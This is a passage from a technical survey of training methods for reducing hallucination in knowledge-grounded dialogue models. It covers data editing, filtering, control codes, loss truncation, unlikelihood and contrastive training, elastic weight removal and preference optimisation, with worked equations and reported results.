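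Another test used 200 questions that the passages could not answer. Raters judged 83.2% of the replies from the best FaithDial-trained model appropriate, against 33.3% for a model trained on *Wizard of Wikipedia*. The FaithDial model's loss also had an added contrastive term, while the other model used a truncated loss. Judging by the hallucination rates, the data probably mattered more than the loss. Switching the data to FaithDial under the truncated loss lowered hallucination from 42.5% to 24.2%, whereas adding the contrastive term to FaithDial training lowered it only from 23.2% to 19.9%. Cross-entropy can also reward abstention only if the training replies contain it, and the FaithDial workers added it deliberately.

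### Filtering out unsupported replies

Filtering needs only a measure that separates good replies from bad ones, not editors, but it discards most of the corpus. The NLI model that Rashkin and colleagues used accepted only 23% of the *Wizard of Wikipedia* training replies, so a filter based on it would keep about 17,000.

The replies that pass an NLI filter would not be typical of good conversation. NLI models often reject honest admissions of ignorance, so a model trained only on the remaining replies would have few examples of declining a question to learn from.

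Dziri and colleagues object that filtering either breaks the flow of a conversation or forces developers to discard it entirely. Discarding entire conversations would leave almost no data. If each reply had an independent 38% chance of being supported, only about 2% of conversations with four wizard replies would be free of unsupported ones.

The objection is weaker if the developer removes training examples instead of turns. Each example contains its own history, so the developer can remove the example that trains the model to produce the claim about loving surfing and keep that claim in the history of the next example. The conversation still makes sense, but the model is then trained to continue conversations that contain inventions, which a faithful system should rarely encounter.

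Rashkin and colleagues filtered the training set, keeping only replies that had no first-person pronouns, shared many words with the passage and passed the NLI test. This left about 12,000 examples, or 16% of the set. On seen topics, the NLI model classed 91.9% of replies from a T5 trained on these examples as entailed, compared with 45.1% for a T5 trained on the full set. For a pretrained model, 12,000 examples may therefore be enough to learn this style of reply. However, no human raters judged the filtered model, and the researchers scored it with the same measures they had used to select its data.

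### Labelling replies with control codes

Rashkin and colleagues' main method keeps every reply but adds control codes, which are special tokens describing the reply, to the input. During training, a program works out the codes from the human reply. When the model is in use, there is no human reply, so the developer sets the codes to the desired values.

| Code | How the program sets it in training | Setting in use |
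|---|---|---|
| Objective voice | Checks the reply for first-person singular pronouns | No first person |
| Lexical precision | Ranks replies by the share of their words found in the passage and divides them into thirds | High |
| Entailment | Runs an NLI model on the passage and the reply | Entailed |

The loss stays the same, but the model now sees the codes as well as the conversation and the passage. The original surfing reply gets the codes for first person and not entailed. The model can learn to associate "I absolutely love" with those codes, which makes it less likely to produce that phrase when it is given the codes for an objective, entailed reply.

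For a given setting of the codes, the model with the lowest loss would reply as people did in the examples with those codes. Training on only those examples has the same optimum, so filtering and labelling should ideally produce the same replies. But a model trained on labelled data can also learn from the other 84% of the corpus, and a developer can switch its style to get personal chat in one product and objective answers in another.

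Neither method can be better than its labels. In the Q² experiments, an NLI model accepted 46.8% of consistent replies and, judging by its overall accuracy, about 16.2% of inconsistent ones. If it made errors at those rates on a corpus in which 62% of replies were unsupported, the unsupported share of the replies it labelled as entailed would be

$$\frac{0.62 \times 0.162}{0.62 \times 0.162 + 0.38 \times 0.468} \approx 0.36$$

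A model that followed the entailment code perfectly would then still hallucinate in 36% of replies. This figure is only illustrative, because the error rates come from a different set of replies and the other two codes would remove some of the mislabelled replies.

With all three codes, the share of T5's replies classed as entailed rose from 45.1% to 89.0% on topics seen in training and from 44.9% to 89.8% on unseen topics. The next table shows what each code contributed on a separate set of conversations about seen topics.

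| Codes used with T5 | No first person | Lexical precision | Classed as entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 63.9% | 44.4% |
| Objective voice | 99.4% | 70.7% | 65.1% |
| Lexical precision | 63.3% | 76.1% | 60.7% |
| Entailment | 80.3% | 77.7% | 80.0% |
| All three | 99.9% | 84.2% | 89.4% |

Avoiding the first person was enough to raise the entailment figure by about 21 points, which shows that much of the unsupported content came with personal talk.

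The codes are defined using these same measures, so the measures favour them. Human raters still found a clear improvement. On a scale from 1 to 5, faithfulness rose from 3.66 to 4.64 and objectivity from 2.82 to 4.53, while relevance to the conversation fell slightly, from 4.84 to 4.66.

### Copying and poor fit

Dziri and colleagues found a much smaller benefit and a larger downside when they reproduced the method for their own tests. On *Wizard of Wikipedia*, control codes lowered T5's hallucination rate from 55.8% to 44.2%, but cooperativeness fell from 2.97 to 1.97. The model's reported abstractiveness score of 0.92 must be a mistake because the scale started at 1, but the model clearly copied a lot.

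Rashkin and colleagues' examples show why such replies can be frustrating. When a user mentions a tough time growing up with red hair, the controlled model replies that red hair occurs naturally in 1–2% of the human population. Another user asks when a chemist created a perfume. The controlled model copies an entire sentence about Coco Chanel, flappers and the liberated spirit of the 1920s, while the uncontrolled model gives only the decade.

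The codes don't help a model draw conclusions from the passage either. When asked whether George Foreman invented the grill named after him, GPT-2 with control codes generates "yes, he did it by michael boehm of batavia, illinois". Almost all the factual wording comes from the passage, but the answer should have been no, because the idea was Boehm's according to the passage.

Adding the codes to FaithDial training lowered hallucination only from 23.2% to 20.8%, which could be chance, while cooperativeness fell from 3.63 to 2.55. The codes also made this model copy much more, so the difficulty of paraphrasing is unlikely to be the main reason FaithDial-trained models produce more hallucinations than their corpus contains.

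Of the three methods, editing has the best evidence from human judgements. It reduced hallucination far more than labelling did, and it also improved the conversation. Filtering takes little enough effort to try first, but a developer would need people to check the results, particularly how the model handles questions that the passage can't answer.

### Labelling instruction data by its use of context

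Labelling can also address a problem in instruction tuning, where training on examples that don't require context leads models to neglect it. Goyal and colleagues removed such examples, while Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, kept them and labelled the examples that do rely on context.

Wang and colleagues first hid a sentence in a long irrelevant text and asked eight open models to retrieve it. Most of the models did worse after instruction tuning. Removing the chat template, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns, largely restored performance, so the models could still find the sentence. With the template, the models paid less attention to the user's text. In the NeurIPS 2025 version of their paper, Wang and colleagues trace this bias to training examples in which the response barely relies on what the user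 provided.

To find examples that do rely on it, they run an already tuned model over the data and measure where it attends:

$$s(Y) = \frac{1}{|Y|} \sum_{y \in Y} \max_{h} \sum_{x \in X} \mathrm{Att}_h(y, x)$$

Here $Y$ is the set of tokens in the response, $X$ is the set of all the user's tokens up to that point, and $\mathrm{Att}_h(y,x)$ is the attention from $y$ to $x$ in attention head $h$ of one middle layer. The score is the share of each response token's attention that goes to the user's text, measured in the head where that share is largest and averaged over the response tokens. If the score is above 0.6, the program adds an indicator token to the instruction. In use, the developer adds the same token when the answer should depend on the context.

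Only 10% of examples passed in ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations with ChatGPT. The share was 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM, two collections written by language models.

Wang and colleagues compared training with and without the indicator for three models on each of these collections. The indicator improved all nine scores on the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD, by between 0.2 and 2.9 points. Sentence retrieval also improved in most cases, sometimes by a large margin. For example, Llama 2 7B trained on ShareGPT recovered 70% of the hidden sentence's keywords with the indicator and 34% without it.

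Their claim that this did not compromise general instruction following is too strong. Scores on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades open-ended answers out of 10, rose in six of the nine comparisons but fell in three, once from 6.5 to 5.7. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the indicator may also capture other features of the labelled examples, much as Rashkin and colleagues' codes also led to copying.

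The evidence for faithfulness is also indirect. The SQuAD evaluation counted an answer as correct if it contained the right phrase, so a model could add an invented detail and still get full marks.

### Training with and without context

In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of context more directly by training models on instruction data with and without the supporting text. They used about 29,000 examples and three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

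Training with context raised average accuracy across 11 datasets by 5.5 points when the test questions came with a passage. The gain was much larger when the passage contradicted common knowledge. On one such dataset, Llama 2's accuracy rose from 54.1% to 75.1%. Without a passage, the models trained with context did worse because they had learned to depend on one. This dependence is acceptable for a system that should abstain when it has no passage, but not for a general assistant.

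Goyal and colleagues found that reliance on context still declined during tuning when every example included context. The two results are compatible, since a model trained with context can end up more grounded than one trained without it but less grounded than it was halfway through training.

Lee and colleagues also varied the share of examples with context while keeping the total fixed. An even mixture gave the best balance of performance on questions with and without passages. Training two models and sending each question to the appropriate one did slightly better, averaging 56.7 compared with 55.6 for the best mixture. For many developers, a gain of about one point won't justify maintaining a second model.

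### The cost to instruction following

In Lee and colleagues' experiments, training with context barely changed the average score on seven general benchmarks (68.4 with context, 68.2 without). But those benchmarks mostly test language understanding and common sense, not whether a model can follow an open-ended request.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dancing in Chains*, did test this and found a serious conflict. They took Vicuna-7B, a model already tuned to follow instructions, and trained it further on question answering and summarisation from supplied text. The table shows an automatic faithfulness score for summaries and full-sentence answers, and GPT-4's ratings of how well the models followed instructions, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

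| Training | Faithfulness | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| Further training on context tasks | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Further training on context tasks and instructions mixed | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| The mixture, then 2,000 selected model-written replies | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Training on ordinary instructions can, in turn, reduce faithfulness. When Wu and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on the context tasks and then on ordinary instructions, faithfulness fell from 0.82 to 0.55, even though the test prompts included an explicit instruction not to add information beyond the supplied text.

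Part of the damage to instruction following comes from the style of the tasks. Reference answers in one of the question-answering sets average six tokens, while those in the instruction data average 305. When Wu and colleagues kept only responses whose length was similar before and after training, the instruction-following score fell by 22.0%, compared with 36.8% without this restriction. Conversational data like FaithDial might do less harm than question answering with short answers, but none of these experiments tested this. Mixing in instruction data recovered most of the lost instruction-following performance while barely reducing faithfulness.

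### Training on replies written by models

The last row of the table comes from a method called RESET. The model trained on the mixture writes several replies to each prompt, using different sampling settings. Automatic judges score the replies for task performance and for either faithfulness or instruction following, and the best reply to each prompt becomes new training data. The faithfulness judge used to select the replies also produced the final scores, so some of the gain from 0.80 to 0.92 may reflect the judge's biases.

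A developer could use the same approach to build grounded conversations without paying people to write them. For conversation summaries, Zhu and colleagues found that adding references written by ChatGPT to the training data improved factual consistency. Current models may also write grounded replies about as faithfully as the FaithDial editors did. The single-digit rates that Cho and colleagues found on financial questions are close to FaithDial's 5.6%, though the subjects and judges were different.

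An automatic judge could remove many of the remaining errors before training. Suppose that the writer hallucinates in a share $h$ of replies, and that the judge catches a share $r$ of those but also rejects a share $f$ of the faithful ones. The hallucination rate in what remains is

$$\frac{h(1-r)}{h(1-r) + (1-h)(1-f)}$$

If $h = 0.05$ and the detector performs as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash did on the same financial benchmark ($r = 0.84$, $f = 0.11$), the rate falls to about 0.9%. This is probably optimistic, because the benchmark used deliberately inserted errors. The judge may be worse at catching a writer's natural mistakes, especially if both are the same model, and the new generator would then learn from every mistake the judge missed.

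Such a filter could also remove justified refusals, which the commercial judges in that benchmark often marked as faults. To keep such refusals in the training data, a developer could pair some questions with passages that don't contain the answer, write refusals for them and exempt these examples from the automatic filter. People would still need to check that the passages lack the answers. The questions also need variety, since models score higher on machine-written conversations than on human ones, and a system trained only on machine-written conversations may be poorly prepared for real users.

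## Changing the loss to discount or penalise unsupported text

Editing, filtering and labelling all require identifying the unsupported replies. A developer can also leave the corpus unchanged and change the loss, either to give suspect replies less weight or to penalise the model for making unsupported text likely. A related method subtracts unwanted behaviour from the model's weights after training.

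### Loss truncation

Log loss gives unpredictable references a lot of influence, so Kang and Hashimoto drop the references with the highest losses during training:

1. Train the model on all the data with ordinary cross-entropy. Early losses say little about which references are bad, and even a bad reference can teach the model to write fluently.
2. Choose a fraction $c$ to drop. From the losses on the last 10,000 examples, find the cutoff that a share $1-c$ of them fall below, and update it every 10,000 examples.
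3. Continue training, but set the loss to zero for every example above the cutoff, so that it no longer affects the weights.

Suppose that $c$ is 0.4 and the current cutoff is 40 nats. The losses in this batch of five replies are invented for illustration.

| Reply | Supported | Loss | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| I love dogs, too! | No | 8 | Yes |
| Red hair occurs naturally in 1–2% of people. | Yes | 18 | Yes |
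| Surfers ride the forward or deep face of a wave. | Yes | 22 | Yes |
| Catch the front of a breaker and you'll usually end up near the beach. | Yes | 41 | No |
| I know a secret cove with great waves. | No | 46 | No |

Truncation reduces the unsupported replies' share of the loss from 40% (54 of 135 nats) to 17% (8 of 48). But it also drops a lively paraphrase and keeps a stock phrase about loving dogs, because the loss measures how predictable a reply is, not whether the passage supports it.

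The size of $c$ limits what truncation can achieve. If a share $u$ of the references is unsupported and truncation drops only unsupported ones, the share left is

$$\frac{u-c}{1-c}$$

With $u = 0.62$, the linguists' figure for *Wizard of Wikipedia*, dropping 20% of the replies leaves at least 52.5% of the rest unsupported, and dropping 40% leaves at least 37% unsupported.

Kang and Hashimoto also prove a version of Pinsker's inequality for truncated data. If $p_t$ is the human distribution $p$ after truncation and $q$ is the model's distribution, then

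$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q)^2 \leq \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, q) + 2c + c^2$$

This bound stays finite even if the model gives zero probability to the dropped references, which would make the ordinary KL divergence infinite. But total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the bound is uninformative once $c$ reaches about 0.41. The main experiment, on news headlines, used $c = 0.6$, so the support for truncation there comes from the results rather than the theorem.

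Loss truncation raised a score based on human judgements of headline quality from 0.58 to 0.70, while a diversity score fell from 0.98 to 0.88. To improve factual accuracy, an added selection step samples many headlines and picks one at random from the tenth with the lowest loss. Raters gave these headlines 3.79 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.63 for the human headlines and 3.51 for beam search from an ordinary model. The comparison did not include an ordinary model with the same selection step, so some of the gain may come from the selection rather than the truncation.

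In dialogue, Dziri and colleagues found that truncation helped only when the data were bad. It lowered the human-judged hallucination rate of a T5 trained on *Wizard of Wikipedia* from 55.8% to 42.5%, a gap of about 2.7 standard errors. For a T5 trained on FaithDial, the rate was 23.2% without truncation and 24.2% with it, and truncation lowered the engagement rating from 2.33 to 2.03. Only about 5.6% of FaithDial's replies are unsupported, so dropping 20% of them would discard at least 14 supported replies in every 100.

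Truncation also left many of the invented personal claims in place. When a user asked whether the other speaker had considered becoming a paramedic, the model trained with truncation on *Wizard of Wikipedia* generated the claim that it was a nurse who works in a hospital. Such claims may well have low losses because they are so common in the corpus.

### When unsupported references do not have higher losses

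In *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, Flores and Cohan (2024) tested truncation's assumption that unsupported references have higher losses, using five datasets for summarising or simplifying text. They counted a reference as unsupported if it contained an entity, such as a name, date or number, that was missing from the source. Before fine-tuning, BART's losses on supported and unsupported references did not differ significantly. After one pass through the data, losses were higher on average for unsupported references, but the difference could be tiny (0.049 against 0.043 on XSum, a set of BBC news summaries). The two groups' losses overlapped so much that no cutoff could separate them well.

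Most words in a reference are not entities, and their losses hide the signal from the few that are. Flores and Cohan therefore decide which examples to drop by adding up the losses on the entity tokens $E$ alone:

$$\text{score} = -\sum_{t \in E} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Examples below the cutoff contribute their full cross-entropy to the loss. The table gives the percentage of outputs with an unsupported entity. The last column shows the results when reference sentences with unsupported entities were removed before training.

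| Dataset | Ordinary training | Truncation | Entity-based truncation | Sentences removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane (medical reviews) | 69.3 | 42.7 | 20.6 | 42.1 |
| MedEasi (medical text) | 35.7 | 4.6 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| ASSET (simplified sentences) | 17.0 | 14.2 | 6.9 | 12.8 |
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 68.1 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 32.0 |
| XSum (news) | 76.9 | 72.6 | 75.5 | 70.0 |

Entity-based truncation beat the original method on two of the five datasets. Flores and Cohan suggest that the other three are too noisy for it. The XSum result has a more direct explanation. After the first pass, unsupported entities had a lower average loss than supported ones (0.95 against 1.35), so the score ranked them in the wrong order.

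Even the large gain on Cochrane may partly come from the model learning to name fewer things, since an automatic measure of faithfulness based on question answering fell from 0.523 under ordinary truncation to 0.446.

This version would also miss much of the problem in dialogue. For example, "I absolutely love to surf" contains no name, date or number, so its score is zero and training would always keep it. A developer could instead sum the losses on first-person claims, but would then need a tool to find them.

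### Unlikelihood training

Truncation makes the model ignore a bad reply. Unlikelihood training makes the model less likely to produce it. Sean Welleck and colleagues introduced the method in 2019 to stop language models from repeating themselves. At each position $t$, the developer supplies a set $\mathcal{C}_t$ of unwanted tokens, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{UL} = -\sum_t \sum_{v \in \mathcal{C}_t} \log\bigl(1 - p(v \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr)$$

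Training minimises the sum of this penalty and the cross-entropy loss, $\mathcal{L}_{CE} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{UL}$, where $\alpha$ sets the penalty's strength. An unwanted token with probability 0.9 adds 2.3 nats to $\mathcal{L}_{UL}$, while one with probability 0.01 adds only 0.01. The gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{UL}$ with respect to the token's score has magnitude $p$, the token's probability, so the penalty acts most strongly on mistakes the model is likely to make.

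Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) applied unlikelihood training to contradictions in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*. Their negative examples came from Dialogue NLI, a collection of sentence pairs from conversations, labelled as entailing, neutral or contradictory. They trained with cross-entropy on the entailing and neutral pairs, and penalised every token of the second sentence in the contradictory pairs. The table shows how the perplexity of different replies changed.

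| Text | Cross-entropy only | With unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed reply | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| Neutral reply | 36.7 | 39.4 |
| Contradictory reply | 12.5 | 248.9 |
| Ordinary conversation | 11.4 | 11.9 |

The ordinary model assigned lower perplexity to contradictions than to neutral replies, probably because contradictions reuse so many words from the sentence they contradict. After a speaker said they did not like running, "I love running" had a slightly lower perplexity (25.5) than "I despise running" (29.9). With unlikelihood training, the perplexity was 226.9 for "I love running" and 9.4 for "I despise running".

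In full conversations, the model ranked a neutral reply above a contradictory one in 69.8% of cases, up from 36.8%. These tests measure how the model ranks sentences it is given, so they don't show how often it contradicts itself when it generates its own replies.

Using the same data for grounded dialogue would also be a mistake, because Li and colleagues treat neutral replies as good examples, and many of those would be extrinsic hallucinations there. A developer would have to treat such replies as negatives too, for instance by using replies that FaithDial's annotators labelled as hallucinated.

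It also matters whether those replies remain among the references. Suppose that at some point in a reply people begin an unsupported claim with probability $u$, and that each such claim serves both as a reference and as a negative example. The combined loss at that point is lowest when the model begins one with probability

$$\frac{u}{1 + \alpha u}$$

With $u = 0.62$, the best probability is 0.38 for $\alpha = 1$ and still 0.09 for $\alpha = 10$. If the developer removes the unsupported claims from the cross-entropy term and uses them only as negatives, the best probability is zero for any positive $\alpha$.

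Unlikelihood training can also discourage copying. On *Wizard of Wikipedia*, 44% of the word sequences in the ordinary model's replies repeated text from its input, compared with 16% for people. Penalising copied sequences lowered the model's share to 23% and slightly reduced its word overlap with the human replies, from 0.368 to 0.346. Li and colleagues did not check whether the replies that copied less were still faithful. *Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Internalization in Dialogue Generation* (2023) builds on unlikelihood training for conversations that come with a knowledge passage.

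### Contrastive training

Contrastive losses compare a good reply with bad ones directly. Dziri and colleagues added one called InfoNCE to T5's training on FaithDial. Let $s^+$ be the dot product of two vectors, one representing the conversation with its knowledge and the other the faithful reply. Let $s_1, \dots, s_m$ be the corresponding dot products for up to eight negatives. The loss is

$$\ln\Bigl(1 + \sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{\,s_j - s^+}\Bigr)$$

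The loss falls when the faithful reply's vector matches the context better than the negatives' vectors do. Suppose the faithful reply has a dot product of 2, one convincing negative has 1, and seven irrelevant ones have −4. Training pushes each negative away from the context in proportion to the exponential of its dot product, so the convincing negative gets about 21 times as much push as the other seven combined. The model therefore learns almost nothing from a batch filled with irrelevant replies.

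Dziri and colleagues made convincing negative examples by altering the knowledge and having a model trained on *Wizard of Wikipedia* reply to the altered version. One type of alteration swaps an entity, for example changing an armadillo's range from South America to Europe. The other swaps a verb, for example making a wave push a surfer away from the shore instead of carrying them towards it. The resulting reply sounds like a wizard's but conflicts with the real passage. They also used original replies that annotators had labelled as hallucinated, which cover invented hobbies and opinions.

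Human-judged hallucination fell from 23.2% to 19.9%. Dziri and colleagues mark the difference as statistically significant, but it is less than one standard error, assuming the two sets of 200 replies are independent. The quality ratings are better evidence that the method helped. On the scale from 1 to 4, cooperativeness rose from 3.63 to 3.79, engagement from 2.33 to 2.60 and abstractiveness from 2.43 to 2.92, whereas control codes lowered all three.

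The FaithDial critic flagged 1.4% of the contrastive model's replies, down from 4.3%. This is weak evidence of greater faithfulness, because the critic and the model were both trained with hallucinated *Wizard of Wikipedia* replies as negative examples.

InfoNCE also needs a faithful reply for each comparison. Dziri and colleagues did not use it on *Wizard of Wikipedia* because that corpus does not pair its hallucinated replies with faithful ones, so the method builds on the editing work rather than replacing it.

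### Penalising only the words that are wrong

InfoNCE treats a reply as one unit, but a hallucination may be a single name, so mixed contrastive learning (MixCL) works on shorter spans. In *Contrastive Learning Reduces Hallucination in Conversations*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2022) start with a correct knowledge sentence and a similar but wrong one. They get the wrong sentence by searching Wikipedia or having the model generate it, with an NLI model checking that it doesn't match the correct knowledge. A program then swaps a span from the wrong sentence into the correct one. For example, in a sentence about Thierry Henry, "He was born and raised in Paris" might become "He was born and raised in Montreal, Quebec, Canada".

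If $\phi_j$ is 1 for the original tokens of the mixed sentence $\tilde{z}$ and 0 for the swapped ones, the loss is

$$-\sum_j \Bigl[\phi_j \log p(\tilde{z}_j \mid \tilde{z}_{<j}, x) + (1-\phi_j)\log\bigl(1 - p(\tilde{z}_j \mid \tilde{z}_{<j}, x)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The loss applies cross-entropy to the original words and unlikelihood to the swapped ones, so the model isn't penalised for the harmless "He was born". Sun and colleagues combine this loss with cross-entropy on the replies and some further training on Wikipedia text.

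Three experts checked 100 replies each on familiar and unfamiliar topics from *Wizard of Wikipedia*. Factual accuracy rose from 76% for BART to 89% for MixCL on familiar topics, and from 82% to 87% on unfamiliar ones. The gain on unfamiliar topics is small enough to be chance. The models received no passage when they replied, so this experiment measured how accurate they were from memory, not how faithful they were to a source.

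Its tests of different negatives are still informative for grounded systems. On familiar topics, the word overlap between the replies and the correct knowledge was 19.1 without the mixed loss, 20.8 with randomly chosen negatives and 22.3 with the similar ones. Nearly half of the improvement therefore came from using similar negatives instead of random ones.

### Weighting tokens by their support

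Another approach keeps cross-entropy but gives some tokens more weight. *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (2024) calls its version focused learning. Apart from any scaling constant, the loss has the form

$$\mathcal{L}_{FL} = -\sum_t w_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, k)$$

The weights come from a factual consistency model, which estimates whether the retrieved passages support the answer. A Shapley value measures how much each token contributes to that estimate, averaged over combinations of the other tokens. Within each answer, the token with the highest value gets a weight of 1 and the one with the lowest gets 0. If the consistency model and the generator split a word differently, every piece of the word gets the same weight.

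This weighting gives a correct fact more influence on the average loss. In the earlier example of a year in a 20-token reply, if the year had a weight of 1 and the other tokens averaged 0.2, the improvement would lower the average loss by about 0.12 nats instead of 0.03.

But a weight of zero only removes a token from the loss, whereas unlikelihood training would make the token less likely. Scaling the weights within each answer also causes a problem for conversational data, because even a completely unsupported reply contains a token with a weight of 1. A developer would need to filter out such replies first or scale the weights across the whole corpus.

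### Subtracting hallucination from the weights

Elastic weight removal leaves the loss unchanged and edits the model after training. *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation* (Daheim, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) first fine-tunes a model on the full corpus, which gives weights $\theta_0$. It then trains a copy further on hallucinated replies to produce an "anti-expert" with weights $\theta_{AE}$. The difference, $\tau = \theta_{AE} - \theta_0$, is how the weights changed as the copy learned to hallucinate.

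An earlier method, task arithmetic, subtracts a fixed multiple of this difference from every weight. Elastic weight removal adjusts the amount for each weight, using its Fisher information:

$$f = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y) \in D} \bigl(\nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x)\bigr)^2$$

This is an average squared gradient, which is large when a small change to the weight would change the model's predictions a lot. With $f_0$ measured on ordinary conversations, $f_\tau$ on hallucinated ones, and $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_1$ set by the developer, the new weights are

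$$\theta' = \frac{\lambda_0 f_0\,\theta_0 - \lambda_1 f_\tau\,\tau}{\lambda_0 f_0 + \lambda_1 f_\tau}$$

Weights that matter mainly for hallucination change more than those that matter for ordinary conversation, which stay close to their old values. Let $s$ be the hallucination term's share of the denominator. If a weight rises from 0.50 to 0.60 in the anti-expert, it ends at 0.488 when $s = 0.02$ and at 0.38 when $s = 0.2$. Most of that change is shrinkage towards zero, because the published formula multiplies $\theta_0$ by $1-s$ as well as subtracting part of $\tau$.

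For *Wizard of Wikipedia*, the anti-expert was trained on replies that FaithDial's annotators had labelled as hallucinated. On other corpora, Daheim and colleagues replaced the passage in each example with one from a random conversation, so that the human reply no longer followed from it. This worked about as well as labelled data, so the method can be used without annotators.

The experiments used Flan-T5, a version of T5 tuned to follow instructions. Three experts judged replies to 218 examples, scoring cooperativeness from 1 to 3 and paraphrasing from 1 to 2.

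| System on *Wizard of Wikipedia* | Supported | Cooperative | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 72.3% | 1.74 | 1.19 |
| Flan-T5 with weight removal and weights that favour paraphrase | 75.1% | 1.62 | 1.25 |
| Control codes | 85.5% | 1.58 | 1.12 |
| Control codes and task arithmetic | 88.8% | 1.58 | 1.16 |
| Control codes and weight removal | 96.8% | 1.50 | 1.08 |

Adding weight removal to control codes cut the share of unsupported replies from 14.5% to 3.2%, far more than chance would explain, but the replies were also less cooperative and copied more. The other system with weight removal started from plain Flan-T5, without control codes, and also added weights from a second model trained on replies that paraphrase. It copied slightly less than plain Flan-T5, but its share of supported replies was only 2.8 points higher, which could be due to chance. The experts did not judge weight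 removal alone. As measured by the FaithDial critic, it lowered hallucination from 24.3% to 18.1% in the smaller Flan-T5, only slightly better than task arithmetic's 19.4%.

For models trained on FaithDial, the critic flagged only 0.3% of replies before weight removal and 0.1% after. The Q² score did not change.

### What each method needs

| Method | What the developer must supply | Evidence on dialogue |
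|---|---|---|
| Loss truncation | A fraction to drop | Less hallucination on *Wizard of Wikipedia*, no gain on FaithDial |
| Unlikelihood | Unwanted replies or tokens | Contradictions become less likely; effect on written replies not measured |
| InfoNCE | Faithful replies and realistic negatives | Small drop in hallucination on FaithDial, better conversation |
| MixCL | Correct knowledge, similar wrong knowledge and tools to find spans | More accurate replies from memory |
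| Focused learning | A factual consistency model | Designed for answers with citations |
| Elastic weight removal | Hallucinated replies or mismatched passages | Large gain on top of control codes, with more copying |

Truncation is the easiest to try. It suits a corpus in which unsupported replies are a minority and hard to predict, but not one full of stock personal remarks. After people have cleaned the data, truncation has little left to remove, and a contrastive loss makes more sense because each edited reply can be paired with its original. Elastic weight removal can use an uncleaned corpus and, unlike methods that run several models at once, adds no computation when the system replies. Because of its effect on copying, a developer should have people rate the conversation as well as the facts.

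For T5, truncating the loss on *Wizard of Wikipedia* still achieved much less than editing the replies. The dialogue experiments also date from 2019 to 2023 and used small models, whose typical mistakes may differ from those of current models. Negatives prepared in advance can become outdated even within one training run, because the model may stop making the old mistakes and start making new ones.

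## Training on preferences and on rewards for supported replies

A developer can avoid outdated negatives by having the model write replies during training and scoring how well the grounding knowledge supports each one. Because the score applies to a whole reply, the training objective can include it directly.

Let $R(y)$ be 1 if the knowledge supports reply $y$ and 0 if it does not. Let $q_0$ be the model before this training and $q$ the model being trained. A common objective is to maximise

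$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[R(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q_0)$$

The KL term keeps the model close to its starting point so that it goes on writing fluently, and $\beta$ sets how strongly. The best possible $q$ multiplies the starting probability of each reply by $e^{R(y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the starting model gives unsupported replies a share $u$ of its probability, the best model gives them

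$$\frac{u}{u + (1-u)\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

With $u = 0.62$, the share of unsupported replies is 18% for $\beta = 0.5$ and 1.1% for $\beta = 0.2$. The best model under cross-entropy on the same corpus would stay at 62%. The calculation assumes a perfect judge, which no developer has.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, aims at the same optimum without scoring new replies during training. It needs pairs of replies to the same conversation and knowledge, one supported ($y^+$) and one unsupported ($y^-$). Rearranging the formula for the best model gives $R(y) = \beta \log \frac{q(y)}{q_0(y)}$ plus a constant that is the same for both replies. DPO treats this quantity as an implied reward and trains the model to make it higher for the supported reply:

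$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{q(y^+)}{q_0(y^+)} - \beta \log\frac{q(y^-)}{q_0(y^-)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the knowledge is the surfing passage. The supported reply is "I'm a bot, so I can't surf, but a wave usually carries the surfer towards the shore", and the unsupported one is "I absolutely love to surf, and the waves here are great". The log-probabilities below are invented, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

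| Stage | Supported reply | Unsupported reply | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −40 | −30 | 0.69 |
| One possible result | −36 | −42 | 0.18 |
| Another possible result | −44 | −60 | 0.07 |

At the start, both ratios are 1, so the loss is $\ln 2$. In the second row, the log-probability of the supported reply has risen by 4 nats and that of the unsupported reply has fallen by 12, so the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.1 \times 16)$, or 0.18.

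The last row has the lowest loss, although the supported reply has become about 55 times less likely than at the start. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, so training can lower it while making both replies less likely. The lost probability goes to other replies, which may also be unsupported. Adding cross-entropy on the supported reply counteracts this.

### Making unsupported examples by noisy decoding

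Like the contrastive loss for FaithDial, DPO needs convincing unsupported examples. *RAC* (Kebir, Guigue and colleagues, 2026) generates them automatically for conversational search. When a user's query is ambiguous, the system retrieves passages and asks one clarifying question. The passages should contain whatever the question asks about, although questions normally need no support. For a query about the cartoon *Family Guy*, for example, one model's question mentioned season 17, which was not in the passages.

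They train the system in four steps:

1. Fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B with cross-entropy to write clarifying questions from the query and the passages.
2. Fine-tune another copy on the query alone. Its questions sound natural but don't depend on the passages.
3. Generate an unsupported question token by token. At each position, draw the token from the query-only model with probability $\alpha$, and from the grounded model otherwise. The main experiments use $\alpha = 0.7$.
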